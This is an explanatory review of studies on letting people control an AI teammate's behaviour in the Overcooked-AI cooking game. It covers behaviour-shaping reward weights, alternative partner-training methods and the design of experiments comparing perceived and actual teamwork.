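# Human control of AI teammates in shared workspaces: effects on perceived and actual teamwork

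## What it means to control an AI teammate

An AI teammate is a program that works with a person on the same job, at the same time and with the same goal. McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, studied one in a small on-screen kitchen. The person steers one cook and the AI steers the other. They make onion soup together, and both score whenever either one delivers a bowl. Before a round starts, the person sees two settings for the AI's cook, "Delivering Dishes" and "Onions in Pot", and can set each to Encourage, Neutral or Discourage. Someone who wants to serve can set "Delivering Dishes" to Discourage, and the AI's cook should then mostly leave the plates alone.

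Control over an AI teammate might improve the team's performance, or it might only make the team feel better to the person in control. These effects could easily differ. For example, a person might enjoy running a kitchen even if it serves fewer soups, or feel useless in one that serves more. Earlier surveys and design guides listed control among the things people want from an AI teammate, but McDonald and Gonzalez point out that few studies had tested such advice in settings where both the person and the AI act.

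In a shared workspace, a person and an AI each act on the same objects at the same time towards a common goal. This excludes AI systems that only give advice. In one condition of *Teammates Instead of Tools*, an experiment on spotting targets, the software suggests whether an object is friendly, neutral or hostile, and the person decides and updates the map. Only the person's actions change anything, so bad advice does little harm to someone who ignores it. In a shared workspace, the person can't ignore an AI that is blocking their way. The definition also excludes remote operation, such as driving an undersea robot by joystick, because the person acts through the machine, which has no plan of its own to coordinate with.

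The wider literature uses the term "human-agent team" more loosely. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 studies and excluded those in which people merely used an AI-supported tool. But its search included decision-support systems, so a paper with "human-agent team" in its title may be about an AI that only gives advice.

Shared workspaces also exist outside games. In *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (Son, Kim et al., 2026), professional designers and an AI agent edited the same canvas in the design program Figma. The first version of the agent sometimes misread or undid changes that designers made while it was working, and the designers became reluctant to step in.

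### The kitchen

The kitchen comes from Overcooked-AI, a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked* that Carroll, Shah and colleagues built to make coordination difficult (*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, 2019). It has since inspired much follow-up work (McDonald and Gonzalez, *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, 2026).

A cook can move in four directions, stand still, or "interact" with whatever is in front of it. To make a soup, the cooks put three onions in a pot and wait 20 time steps. One of them then scoops the soup onto a plate and carries it to the serving area. Each soup takes about five tasks, which the two cooks have to divide without being able to talk. They also have to stay out of each other's way, because two cooks cannot occupy the same spot, according to the player instructions in *CooT* (2025). In the original version, both players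 receive 20 points for each delivery, no matter who did the work. McDonald and Gonzalez award one point per soup instead, which doesn't change the incentives.

Carroll and colleagues designed five layouts, which later researchers have kept as a standard set.

| Layout | What makes it hard | Can one cook make and serve a soup alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | One small space where the cooks easily collide | Yes |
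| Asymmetric Advantages | One cook is better placed to fill pots, the other to serve | Yes |
| Coordination Ring | Both cooks travel round a ring and can block each other | Yes |
| Forced Coordination | One cook has the supplies, the other has the pots and the serving area | No |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions across a counter beats carrying them round, which is not obvious | Yes |

Only Forced Coordination requires cooperation. In the other four kitchens cooperation helps, but a team can still make a fair number of soups while one cook does nothing. When cleaning their recordings of human pairs, Carroll and colleagues excluded games that scored below roughly what one person could manage alone. In Cramped Room that threshold was 220 points, or eleven soups in about 1,200 time steps. They also give a threshold of 160 for Forced Coordination, though it cannot literally be a solo score.

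The value of a given kind of control also depends on the layout. In Cramped Room, telling the AI to stop delivering dishes divides the labour. In McDonald and Gonzalez's setup of Forced Coordination, the same instruction hurts the score, because the AI's cook does all the potting, plating and delivering while the person hands over supplies.

### How the AI's cook learns to play

The AI's cook follows a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. It is usually written π(*a* | *o*), the probability of action *a* given observation *o*. In reinforcement learning, a program learns this policy by playing the game repeatedly, receiving a numerical reward when a soup is delivered, and adjusting the policy to increase the expected total reward. McDonald and Gonzalez trained their policies for 500 million steps of the game.

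Training requires a second cook, and the most convenient choice is a copy of the program. In this method, called self-play, the same policy controls both cooks. Self-play had already produced programs that beat human experts at competitive games such as Go, but Carroll and colleagues explain why it works poorly for cooperation. If a program's strategy assumes perfect play from others, an opponent's mistake does it no harm, but a partner's mistake can greatly lower their shared score. In their worked example, the program aims for an outcome worth 8 points that depends on the person choosing well, but the person chooses badly and the pair gets 1 point, the worst possible result.

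In the Coordination Ring kitchen, AI cooks trained through self-play usually settled on one direction of travel for a given errand. People had no such preference, so the two collided and kept colliding until the person gave way. One remedy is a partner that adapts by itself, which Carroll and colleagues partly achieved by training against a model of human play. Another is control, which lets the person change the partner's habits directly.

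### Four ways to control a partner

A person chooses **settings** before the round. In McDonald and Gonzalez's kitchen, the choice applies for the whole round and stays on the screen. The AI decides everything else, including the route, the timing and what to do when someone is in the way. A setting here is also weaker than an order, because the training method behind it, behaviour shaping, gives the partner extra reward or penalty for particular acts. This makes those acts more or less likely without ruling any of them out. After each round in which people could see the settings, they rated how well the partner had followed them.

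People give **commands** during the round. *An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration in a Shared Workspace* (Salikutluk, Schöpper et al., 2024) uses an office inspired by *Overcooked*, in which a person and a robot on opposite sides of a counter process deliveries of documents and books. Only the person can pick up documents and only the robot can pick up their labels, so neither can finish a folder alone. The person can click on a command, such as sorting books, at any moment. The robot decides how to carry out the command and, in some versions, what to do afterwards. Commands give finer control than a setting but take more attention, because the person is also steering their own avatar.

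With **approval**, the AI proposes an action and waits for a yes or a no. Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026), in *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, had teams agree beforehand which actions needed sign-off and from whom, while the rest went ahead unchecked. The "people" on these teams were language models playing roles. The AI still chooses what to propose, which can be most of the decision. Much also depends on what happens when the person doesn't respond. *Teammates Instead of Tools* distinguishes consent, where the agent's decision takes effect if the person approves it, from veto, where the decision takes effect and the person can change it. A distracted person therefore stalls a consent system but not a veto system.

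**Rule editing** happens between rounds. The person can read the partner's policy as a set of rules, such as "if a pot holds fewer than three onions, fetch an onion", and rewrite them. A changed rule affects what the partner does in every later situation it covers, and the AI follows the rules as written. Rule editing allows more changes than settings, which offer only the choices a designer thought of in advance, but it needs a policy that a person can read, and a neural network is not one. It also takes work. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a committee's review of the field, describes a similar approach called programmable control, in which people specify tasks and parameters for the machine, and warns that setting it up for different conditions is a significant burden. The review contrasts this with a "playbook" of preset behaviours, which is easier to use and in that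 respect closer to the kitchen's settings.

### Control and autonomy

One way to describe control is along a single line from human control to machine autonomy. The best-known version is Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, which *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces to undersea teleoperation. At level 1 the machine offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, at level 5 it acts if the person approves, and at level 10 it acts alone and ignores the person.

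The National Academies committee describes a long debate over levels-of-automation scales. Critics say the scales treat people and machines as interchangeable parts. Defenders reply that the levels at least give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning, and that a system can change level as it works. The person changes the level in adaptable automation, and the system changes it in adaptive automation.

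In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) rebuilt the scale around the user's role, which goes from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer. They treat autonomy as a design decision separate from ability. For example, a highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action.

The single line is still misleading, as the office robot shows. Salikutluk and colleagues gave the robot four fixed levels of autonomy. Suppose it is clearing trash when the doorbell rings, and the team will lose a delivery if nobody answers in time. With no autonomy, the robot keeps clearing trash. With low autonomy, it asks the person what to do. With moderate autonomy, it proposes answering the door and waits for a reply. With high autonomy, it goes to the door and tells the person that it is switching tasks.

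If the person then orders the robot back to the trash, all four versions obey. At the two highest levels of autonomy, the robot may question the order once and suggest an alternative, but it follows the order unless the person accepts the suggestion. The person has the final say at every level, and the versions differ in how they behave when the person isn't giving orders.

We can ask at least two questions about any partner: what does it do when given instructions, and what does it do when left alone? *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making* makes a related distinction within autonomy, between self-sufficiency, the ability to do a task without help, and self-directedness, the ability to choose one's own goals. The office robot can be quite self-sufficient, but it cannot change the team's goal.

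Final authority over an AI teammate is less useful to a person who doesn't notice when to use it. In the office task, people saw only what was in their avatar's field of view and could miss the doorbell entirely. Oversight is the ability to notice that an AI is acting wrongly and correct it in time, so it requires more than an AI that obeys.

### Predictable and directable

The idea that a machine teammate should take direction is older than any of these experiments. Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, started from what people need in order to work together. They must agree to cooperate, keep up a stock of common knowledge, and be both predictable and directable to one another. Directability is the capacity to assess and deliberately modify what another party is doing as conditions and priorities change.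 (For machines, the authors suggest doing this through "policies", by which they mean limits that people set on a system's behaviour. This is nearly the reverse of a policy in reinforcement learning, which is the behaviour itself.)

Klein and colleagues also argued that the more a system adapts to its operator on its own initiative, the harder it becomes to predict, and the more reluctant the operator may be to adapt in return. This is a reason to address those collisions in the ring by giving the person control rather than by making the partner adapt, but the article reports no experiment that compares the two. Predictability also complicates any test of control, because a person who has just set a partner to leave the dishes alone can direct it and also knows roughly what it will do. The person might value that knowledge more than the ability to direct the partner.

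### Perceived and actual teamwork

Perceived teamwork is what people report about the partner and the collaboration, including how effective it was, how smoothly it went and whether they enjoyed it. Actual teamwork is what the team did, meaning its score and how much the two members' actions depended on each other. Both measures are needed because a score alone may not show how the members worked together. In one version of Asymmetric Advantages, Carroll and colleagues found that a partner trained on human data had learned to leave most of the hard work to its simulated human teammate. Similarly, felt control is how much control a person reports having, which may differ from how much the partner's behaviour actually depends on them.

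McDonald and Gonzalez think perceived teamwork deserves attention for its own sake. They argue that as AI improves, some teams will do worse with a person than without one, and that the reason to include people, especially when little is at stake, may be that they like taking part. This argument is reasonable for a cooking game but much weaker for a cockpit. In both settings, perceived and actual teamwork need separate evidence, and the wording of questionnaires makes them easy to confuse. For example, after each round McDonald and Gonzalez asked people how far they agreed that "my partner was effective as a teammate". The answers are opinions about performance, and they may conflict with the number of soups served.

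## Training a partner whose behaviour people can set

Testing whether settings help a team requires a partner whose behaviour changes with its settings. Ordinary self-play does not produce one, because changing a self-play policy's habits requires training it again with a different reward. Behaviour shaping, the method McDonald and Gonzalez used for their cook, combines many such training runs into one. It produces a single policy that has learned many sets of habits, and people choose among them by setting a few numbers.

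### How behaviour shaping works

The policy receives two inputs, the usual observation of the kitchen and a short list of weights. In symbols, π(*a* | *o*) becomes π(*a* | *o*, ω), where ω (omega) stands for the weights. Each weight belongs to one act that a person can recognise on the screen, and it determines how much extra reward the cook earns for that act. McDonald and Gonzalez chose three acts: delivering a soup, putting an onion in a pot, and plating a soup, which means scooping it from the pot onto a dish. At each time step a cook earns

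*r′* = *R* + ω₁*D* + ω₂*N* + ω₃*P*

*R* is the team reward, which is 1 when either cook delivers a soup and 0 otherwise. *D*, *N* and *P* are 1 when this cook delivers a soup, places an onion or plates a soup, respectively, at that step, and 0 otherwise. Both cooks receive the team reward whatever their weights, but the extra rewards go only to the cook that performs the act. The general form is *r′* = *R* + Σψₖ(*s*, *a* | ωₖ), where *s* is the state of the kitchen, *a* is what both cooks do, and ψₖ is the extra reward for the *k*th behaviour. A designer can therefore add as many behaviours as they can define.

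Training repeats the following loop:

1. Start a new round of 1,000 time steps.
2. Draw three weights at random for each cook, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Keep them fixed for the round.
3. At each step, give each cook its own observation and its own weights, and let the policy choose an action for each.
4. Update the kitchen, and pay each cook the team reward plus its own extra rewards.
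5. Adjust the policy so that it earns more in total, and begin again with new weights.

Placing an onion might increase a cook's reward in one round and reduce it in the next. Only the weights show which kind of round it is, so a policy that responds to them earns more reward than one that ignores them, which makes the partner controllable.

Each cook receives its own weights but not its partner's. Because the weights are random, it trains with many kinds of partner, including some that rush to deliver and some that avoid the pots. McDonald and Gonzalez expected this variety to make the policy better at working with people, whose habits also aren't among its inputs.

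By the time a person plays, training is over and the weights are inputs that someone can set by hand. McDonald and Gonzalez labelled −1 "Discourage", 0 "Neutral" and 1 "Encourage". The kitchen screen in their second experiment had two settings rather than three, because "Delivering Dishes" changed the weights for delivering and plating together. With three positions each, the two settings give nine possible partners from the same network.

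### What the AI earns for one soup

The rewards for a single soup, which takes three onions, one plating and one delivery, illustrate what the settings do and where they might have unintended effects. The figures below are calculated from the formula and are not results from the paper. They leave out the usual slight discount on later rewards.

Suppose the delivery weight is −1 and the others are 0. If the AI's cook delivers the soup, it earns 1 from the team reward and loses 1 for the act, for a total of 0. If the person delivers the soup, the AI earns 1. The AI therefore does better by leaving the delivery to the person, but it earns that 1 only if the soup is delivered.

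The table gives the AI's total for one finished soup, by setting and by who did the work. "Serving" means plating and delivering.

| Weights | AI does everything | AI places onions, person serves | Person places onions, AI serves | Person does everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All neutral | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only delivery discouraged | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Onions encouraged, serving discouraged | 2 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
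| Onions discouraged, serving encouraged | 0 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| All encouraged | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| All discouraged | −4 | −2 | −1 | 1 |

In the two rows with opposite settings, the AI and the person divide the work. When onions are encouraged and serving is discouraged, the AI gets the most reward if it fills the pots and the person serves. When the settings are reversed, it gets the most reward if it serves and the person fills the pots.

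In the last row, where everything is discouraged, the AI does best by keeping out of the way. It scores 1 − 3 − 1 − 1 = −4 for a soup it makes alone and 0 for standing still, and it can still gain 1 from each soup the person makes alone. McDonald and Gonzalez left this combination out "to avoid degeneracy" when they later assigned settings to participants at random.

"Discourage" is not a ban, because the AI will still take a discouraged action if doing so leads to enough reward. Suppose that onions are encouraged, serving is discouraged, and the person leaves the AI to work alone. Once the pots are full, the AI can't place any more onions. It receives 2 in penalties and 1 from the team reward for serving a soup, a net loss of 1. But serving also empties a pot, and filling it with three more onions earns the AI 3, for an overall gain of 2. A person might be glad that the AI serves, since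 otherwise the kitchen would stop, or might reasonably conclude that it is ignoring its instructions.

The onion setting is also stronger than it appears from its label. A soup needs three onions but only one delivery, so a weight of 1 on onions is worth three times as much per soup as a weight of 1 on delivering. A participant would not learn this from the screen.

### Testing the partner with its settings hidden

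McDonald and Gonzalez first had to check that behaviour shaping produced a competent partner, because otherwise an experiment on control would only show how people feel about controlling an incompetent one. They recruited 59 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for paid online tasks, and had each of them compare a behaviour-shaping partner with a self-play partner ten times, twice in each of the five kitchens. In each comparison, the participant played a 45-second round with each partner in the same kitchen, in random order, and then said which partner they preferred.

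Participants could not adjust any settings in this experiment, and the behaviour-shaping partner's weights were all 0. Zero weights remove the extra rewards and reduce the formula to *r′* = *R*, the same reward the self-play policy learned to maximise. The two partners also had the same learning algorithm and amount of training. McDonald and Gonzalez tuned the training parameters on self-play and reused them for behaviour shaping, which if anything favoured self-play. The policies differed in the experience they learned from, so the comparison is a fairly clean test of whether training with random weights produces a better partner.

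In four of the five kitchens, teams with the behaviour-shaping partner delivered significantly more soups (*p* < 0.01 in each), and most participants preferred that partner. Forced Coordination was the exception on both measures.

Forced Coordination failed because only the right-hand cook performs the three weighted acts. The left-hand cook's only job is handing over supplies, which has no weight, so changing that cook's weights doesn't change its incentives. In the experiment, the AI was always the right-hand cook, so it had trained without the variety in its partners' incentives that helped in the other kitchens.

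McDonald and Gonzalez add that the left-hand cook had less chance to learn its job, because its partner sometimes had no incentive to finish a soup. The right-hand cook's total reward for a soup is 1 + ω₁ + 3ω₂ + ω₃. With weights drawn from the normal distribution, this total is negative in roughly 38% of rounds. In those rounds the right-hand cook loses reward by completing a soup, so the left-hand cook may do everything right without any soup being delivered. An extra reward for putting supplies on the counter might have helped, since it would have given the left-hand cook varied habits too.

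The partner's success in the other kitchens is encouraging, but the comparison was an easy one. In the Cramped Room demonstration in *CoGrid*, McDonald and Gonzalez found that two copies of a self-play policy delivered about 7.5 soups per round, substantially more than the policy delivered with a person. The validation experiment did not include any of the stronger methods that others had developed for the same game. It also tested only the neutral setting, so it gives no evidence that the partner plays well, or follows the weights, when someone sets them to anything else. Because scores and preferences moved together, we can't tell whether people liked the partner for anything besides the extra soups.

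### Where settings can go wrong

People can set only the behaviours that a designer has defined, and none of McDonald and Gonzalez's three weights controls movement. People couldn't use them to change the cook's direction of travel in Coordination Ring, so the better scores in that kitchen must have come from the varied training and not from anything a person could adjust. Some methods discover distinct behaviours automatically, but McDonald and Gonzalez avoided them because the discovered behaviours may not match what people expect.

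Even a named behaviour may respond weakly to its setting, or drag other behaviours along with it. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy, Many Styles*, measured both faults in a different domain, simulated humanoid robots that learn to walk. Their policies had five adjustable styles: energy use, arm swing, foot clearance, step width and smoothness. The researchers moved one preference through its range in small steps and recorded how all five styles changed. From this they calculated:

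- **Response:** how steeply the chosen style rises as its own preference rises.
- **Leakage:** how much the other four styles change, on average, in either direction.
- **Selectivity:** response divided by leakage, so that a value above 1 means the setting mostly does what its label says.
- **Rank accuracy:** how often, when comparing two positions of a setting, the higher one produces more of the behaviour.

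They also varied when during training the separate rewards are combined. Behaviour shaping adds them up immediately, before the learning algorithm has estimated how well each behaviour is going. In one of the two simulators, behaviour shaping gave about twice the response of the alternatives (0.45 against roughly 0.23) but also about two and a half times the leakage (0.29 against roughly 0.11). Its rank accuracy was 0.85, so turning the setting up failed to produce more of the behaviour in about one comparison in seven. In the other simulator, the response was about equal across methods, and behaviour shaping still leaked the most, though by a smaller margin.

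These numbers don't transfer directly to the kitchen. The robots' preferences had to sum to a fixed total, so raising one always lowered the others, which made some leakage unavoidable. Behaviour shaping draws its weights independently, but cooking still causes some leakage, because a cook that places fewer onions leaves fewer soups for anyone to plate.

An experimenter could easily copy these measurements by pairing the AI's cook with the same simulated partner under each of the nine settings and counting the onions, platings, deliveries and finished soups. McDonald and Gonzalez relied instead on participants' ratings of how well the AI followed its settings. Those ratings are useful, but they measure perceptions. A participant who hands over the serving and then sees the AI fetch a plate might give it a low rating even if its behaviour had changed a great deal.

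### Partners that adapt without settings

The main alternative to giving people settings is to train a partner that can adapt to whatever they do. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, introduced a simple method for this called Fictitious Co-Play. They trained 32 cooks by self-play, differing only in their random starting point, and saved a version of each when it was untrained, half as good as it would become, and fully trained. This gave a pool of 96 partners with different conventions and levels of skill. They then trained one new cook to play well with the whole pool, which no longer learned, so the new cook had to do all the adapting.

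In a study with 114 participants, this cook scored higher than one trained by self-play and one trained with a model of human play, the approach Carroll and colleagues had used. Participants also preferred it to every other partner. Among the weaker partners, people clearly preferred the cook trained with a human model to a cook from a group that had learned together, even though they delivered about the same number of soups with each.

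When Strouse and colleagues left out the early, less skilled versions of the partners, deliveries with a simulated human fell from 10.6 to 4.7 per game. McDonald and Gonzalez argue that behaviour shaping captures the benefits of a population within one policy, but its random weights vary what a partner is rewarded for, not how skilled it is. A cook that is penalised for touching onions may be about as unhelpful as a beginner, so varying the weights could provide some of the same benefit. Testing this would require a direct comparison between the two methods, but McDonald and Gonzalez compared theirs only with self-play.

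Fictitious Co-Play is also limited because every partner in the pool has the same objective. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) showed the consequences in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, using a kitchen that serves both onion and tomato soup. Onion soup is quicker to make, so all the self-play cooks settled on it, and the cook trained with them never learned to make anything else. When a person started a tomato soup, this cook added onions and ruined the order.

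Their solution, Hidden-Utility Self-Play, comes close to behaviour shaping. They gave some of the training partners random weights on game events, so that one might favour tomatoes and another handling dishes. After discarding near-duplicates, they mixed these partners with ordinary ones in a pool of 36 and trained a final cook with that pool. Paired with a scripted partner that only placed tomatoes, this cook scored about 278 points, while cooks from rival methods scored between 16 and 23. In a study with 60 volunteers, people who could play however they liked preferred this cook by a clear margin. When participants were told to maximise the score, it did about as well as its rivals in two simpler kitchens and significantly better in Counter Circuit.

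The random weights in Yu and colleagues' method shape only the practice partners. The cook that plays with people has no such weights and has to infer what they want from what they do. This spares people the effort of choosing, but someone who dislikes how the cook has interpreted their actions can correct it only by playing differently. For both methods, a designer has to list the relevant events in advance.

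Using a population also takes more training. At 100 million steps per policy, a pool of 36 takes at least 3.6 billion steps before the final cook begins its training, against 500 million for one behaviour-shaping policy. The comparison is rough because the implementations differ. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) uses a reward of the same form as behaviour shaping, a team reward plus weighted events, but it uses a separate policy for each of its twelve combinations of weights, so the amount of training grows with the number of combinations. A population can also be made more useful by training a generative model on it. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) does this, then fine-tunes the model with a small amount of human play.

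Any-Play also puts many styles into one policy, and McDonald and Gonzalez describe it as the method most closely related to theirs. Lucas and Allen (2022), in *Any-Play*, trained two agents together. At the start of each game, the "specializer" receives a random number, its "intent", which the "accommodator" doesn't see. The accommodator has to work out the number from how the specializer plays. Both agents receive the reward

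*R* + λ log *q*(*z* | *o*)

where *z* is the intent, *q* is the probability that the accommodator assigns to the correct intent after observation *o*, and λ sets how much this matters compared with the game score. The logarithm is 0 when the accommodator is certain and right, and negative otherwise. The specializer therefore has to develop a recognisably different style for each number while still playing well, and the accommodator has to learn to work with all of them. Lucas and Allen see this as an advantage over Fictitious Co-Play, which relies on a diverse pool but has no mechanism to ensure that the pool is diverse.

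Any-Play was tested in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. The best Any-Play accommodator averaged 14.2 points with agents trained by other methods, compared with 13.1 for the best existing agent. However, it scored lower with a copy of itself than the same agent trained without Any-Play, 22.5 compared with 24.1. The agent that scored highest with a copy of itself, at 24.2, averaged only 5.2 with agents trained by other methods.

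After training, Lucas and Allen keep the accommodator and set the specializer aside, whereas behaviour shaping keeps the policy with the adjustable style. Keeping the specializer would not give people a usable control, because the training reward requires its styles to be distinguishable but not meaningful. Many of their agents had 64 intents, all unlabelled, so a person would have to play with each one to find out what it did.

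## Choosing the conditions to compare

If half the participants can adjust their AI partner's settings and the other half have a partner that decides for itself, comparing their scores and ratings can't show on its own that control is the reason for any improvement. Even when the settings work, the two groups differ in at least four ways, and each difference needs its own comparison.

- **What the person knows.** Someone who can see that the AI's cook will avoid the plates can plan around it, whoever chose the setting. To isolate this, compare fixed settings that people can see with the same settings hidden.
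- **Whether the person chose.** People may be kinder to a partner they helped to set up. A yoked comparison tests this by giving one participant, without a choice, the settings that another participant chose.
- **Whether the choice changes what the partner does.** To isolate this, compare a working menu with a sham menu that looks the same and changes nothing.
- **How busy the person is.** Choosing settings takes time and attention that other participants spend cooking. To isolate this, give people without control something equally demanding to do, or stop the clock while anyone is choosing.

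### Yoked settings

Yoking matters because it gives both groups the same mix of partners, which random settings don't do. McDonald and Gonzalez compared controllable, fixed and hidden partners. They drew the fixed and hidden settings at random, leaving out only the combination that discourages everything. If the other eight combinations were equally likely, half of them discouraged either onions or serving. In Forced Coordination the AI's cook has to do both jobs, so a sensible person would avoid all four. Part of any advantage for the controllable partner could therefore come from avoiding those settings.

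Yoking has a weakness of its own, known from experiments on animal learning in which one animal's responses determine when both it and a paired animal receive a reward or a shock. Individual animals react differently, and only the animal in control gets a schedule that fits its own reactions. The two can therefore end up behaving differently even if control itself has no effect. Similarly, a participant who loves serving will discourage the AI from serving, and the experimenter may then pass that setting to someone who would rather fill pots.

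For a practical question this hardly matters, since getting settings that suit you is part of the purpose of control. To separate the effect of choosing from the effect of having suitable settings, an experimenter could ask everyone which settings they would like before assigning them to conditions. A few yoked participants will receive what they asked for by chance, and the experimenter can compare them with people who asked for the same settings and got them by choosing. But asking beforehand can prime people and may change how they react, especially to a partner that then ignores their answer. Asking afterwards can bias the comparison, because the treatment may have changed their answers. Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025) analyse this trade-off in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*.

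### Sham controls

The best-known test of sham controls comes from social media, where people find it hard to judge whether a setting works. In *The illusion of control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) found that viewers were more satisfied with their feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls did anything. Viewers often blamed themselves when the feed didn't match their expectations.

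Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, ran a larger test and found a much smaller effect. Their 762 American adults browsed a Twitter feed for a minute with either no setting, a slider that filtered posts by popularity, an identical slider that showed a random batch of posts, or a button that only swapped the first two threads. Hsu and colleagues estimated that providing a setting raised satisfaction by about 0.13 points, whereas a placebo slider in the earlier work had raised it by about 1 point on a seven-point scale. The gain came only from people who used a slider, and fewer than a third of those who had one used it.

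The earlier study could not rule out that its sham slider was useful. It showed ten posts at a time, and moving the slider brought up new ones even when the slider was broken. A kitchen menu that drew new random settings whenever someone touched it would have the same fault, because using it would change the AI partner. A sham menu should leave the AI's cook at neutral whatever the person selects, and the experiment also needs a condition with the same neutral cook but no menu. Comparing these two conditions measures the effect of believing that you have control.

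Sham controls are harder to keep believable in a kitchen than in a content feed. Someone who sets "Delivering Dishes" to Discourage and then watches the AI deliver three soups will probably decide that the menu is broken, and their rating afterwards will measure irritation. Sham controls work best when rounds are short and the settings are subtle.

A less deceptive option is to vary real control by degrees. In *Virtual Co-Embodiment* (2019), two people shared one virtual body. Each person had 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the control over its movements and reported after each trial how much in control they felt. A kitchen experiment could similarly multiply the weights a person chose by a fraction between 0 and 1.

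An experimenter shouldn't count on a large effect from choice alone. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports 17 experiments with 10,825 people. Having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get the outcome they wanted, unless it really did make that outcome more likely.

### A good autonomous partner

If the autonomous partner is bad enough, almost any means of correcting it will look valuable. People would surely welcome some control over a self-play cook that keeps blocking the ring, but their preference would mainly be evidence of how badly the cook plays.

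The most convenient comparison is the behaviour-shaping policy with all its weights set to neutral. It is the same network as the controllable partner, so differences in training can't explain the result. A tougher comparison is the best single combination of settings for that kitchen, found in pilot games and then fixed for everyone. If people who choose their own settings do no better than this, a designer could have made the choice once for all of them. An adaptive partner, such as the Fictitious Co-Play cook, is also worth including if the aim is to decide which partner to use. It is trained differently, though, so a gap between it and the controllable partner would have more than one possible cause.

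Luck in training also matters, because the same method can produce better or worse partners from different random starting points. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) compared six methods with 73 people and drew the partner for each game at random from eight trained versions. McDonald and Gonzalez trained five versions and used the best. Using a single version is less of a problem when every condition uses the same network, but the result then strictly applies only to that network.

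The conditions should be the same apart from the factor being tested. For example, both conditions in *Human Tool* (2026), a study of language-model assistants, had the same model, interface, memory, software tools, time limit and number of turns. They differed only in whether the AI could call on the person for help the way it calls on a piece of software.

### The time that control takes

Settings take little time because people choose them before the round, but giving commands can take a lot. In the office task of Salikutluk and colleagues, people gave an average of 30 commands to the robot with no autonomy and 16 to the robot with high autonomy. A low score with the no-autonomy robot might mean that people gave poor commands, or only that they had less time for their own work.

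Whether the clock should run while people operate the controls depends on the research question. A real team would lose time using the controls, so the clock should run in a test of whether they are worth having. If the question is whether a responsive partner helps in itself, the clock should stop and every condition should have the same pause. Participants without control can spend the pause on a choice that doesn't matter, such as the colour of the AI's hat, which also keeps the amount of clicking equal across conditions.

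### Who plays with which partner

In a within-person design, each participant plays with every partner. In a between-person design, each plays with only one.

People differ greatly in how well they play, and a within-person design largely removes those differences by comparing each person with themselves. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) used this design: participants played three kitchens with one partner, filled in a questionnaire about that partner, and then did the same with two others. The researchers randomised the order of the partners because the last one would otherwise benefit from all the practice. Names can also influence people, so *CooT* hid the algorithms' names and identified each partner only by a colour.

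Randomising the order doesn't prevent one condition from affecting the next. Someone who has just had control may resent losing it, and so rate the fixed partner lower than someone who never had control would. Hsu and colleagues checked for this in a small within-person follow-up and found little sign of it, but one minute with a Twitter slider is a mild experience of control. The problem is much worse with a sham menu, because anyone who has used the working menu will notice that the sham doesn't work.

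A between-person design avoids these effects but needs more people. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) tested whether explanations from an AI cook help, and assigned people in blocks of six, two to each of three conditions. Blocking keeps the groups equal in size throughout, so if different kinds of people start signing up halfway through, they can't end up mostly in one condition.

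Either design needs practice rounds, even if scores look flat. In the *CoGrid* study by McDonald and Gonzalez, pairs of people improved steadily over 20 rounds in Cramped Room, while people with an AI partner showed no significant change. McDonald and Gonzalez think the second group kept learning too, but the scores didn't show it because the AI could do most of the work alone. Longer rounds also help. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) used four-minute games, several times longer than usual in this kitchen, partly to make the scores less random.

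### The trouble with adjusting for score

People tend to like a partner more when the team scores well. It is therefore tempting to ask whether they like control "at the same score", and to adjust the ratings for score in a statistical model, as McDonald and Gonzalez did. The following causal diagram, written out in words, shows the problem:

- control → score → rating: settings help the team make more soup, and people like making more soup.
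- control → rating: people like having a say, whatever the score.
- skill → score, and skill → rating: better players make more soup, and may also enjoy the game more or less than others do.

Adjusting for score blocks the path in the first line, so the estimate leaves out any benefit of control that comes through extra soup. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) calls this over-control bias. The bias would be acceptable if the adjusted figure measured only the path in the second line, but it does not, because of the path in the third.

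Suppose, as an invented example, that control adds two soups to a round and each unit of skill adds one. Control also raises the rating by 1 point directly, each soup raises it by half a point, and each unit of skill raises it by another half point. The full effect of control on the rating is then 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2 points, of which 1 is direct.

Among teams that made eight soups, the people with control are two units less skilled than those without it, because control accounts for two of their soups. Their lower skill reduces their ratings by 1 point, which exactly cancels the direct benefit of control. The adjusted effect is therefore zero, even though people in this example like having control. If skilled players were instead harder to please, with ratings falling by half a point per unit of skill, the adjusted effect would be 2 points, double the true direct effect.

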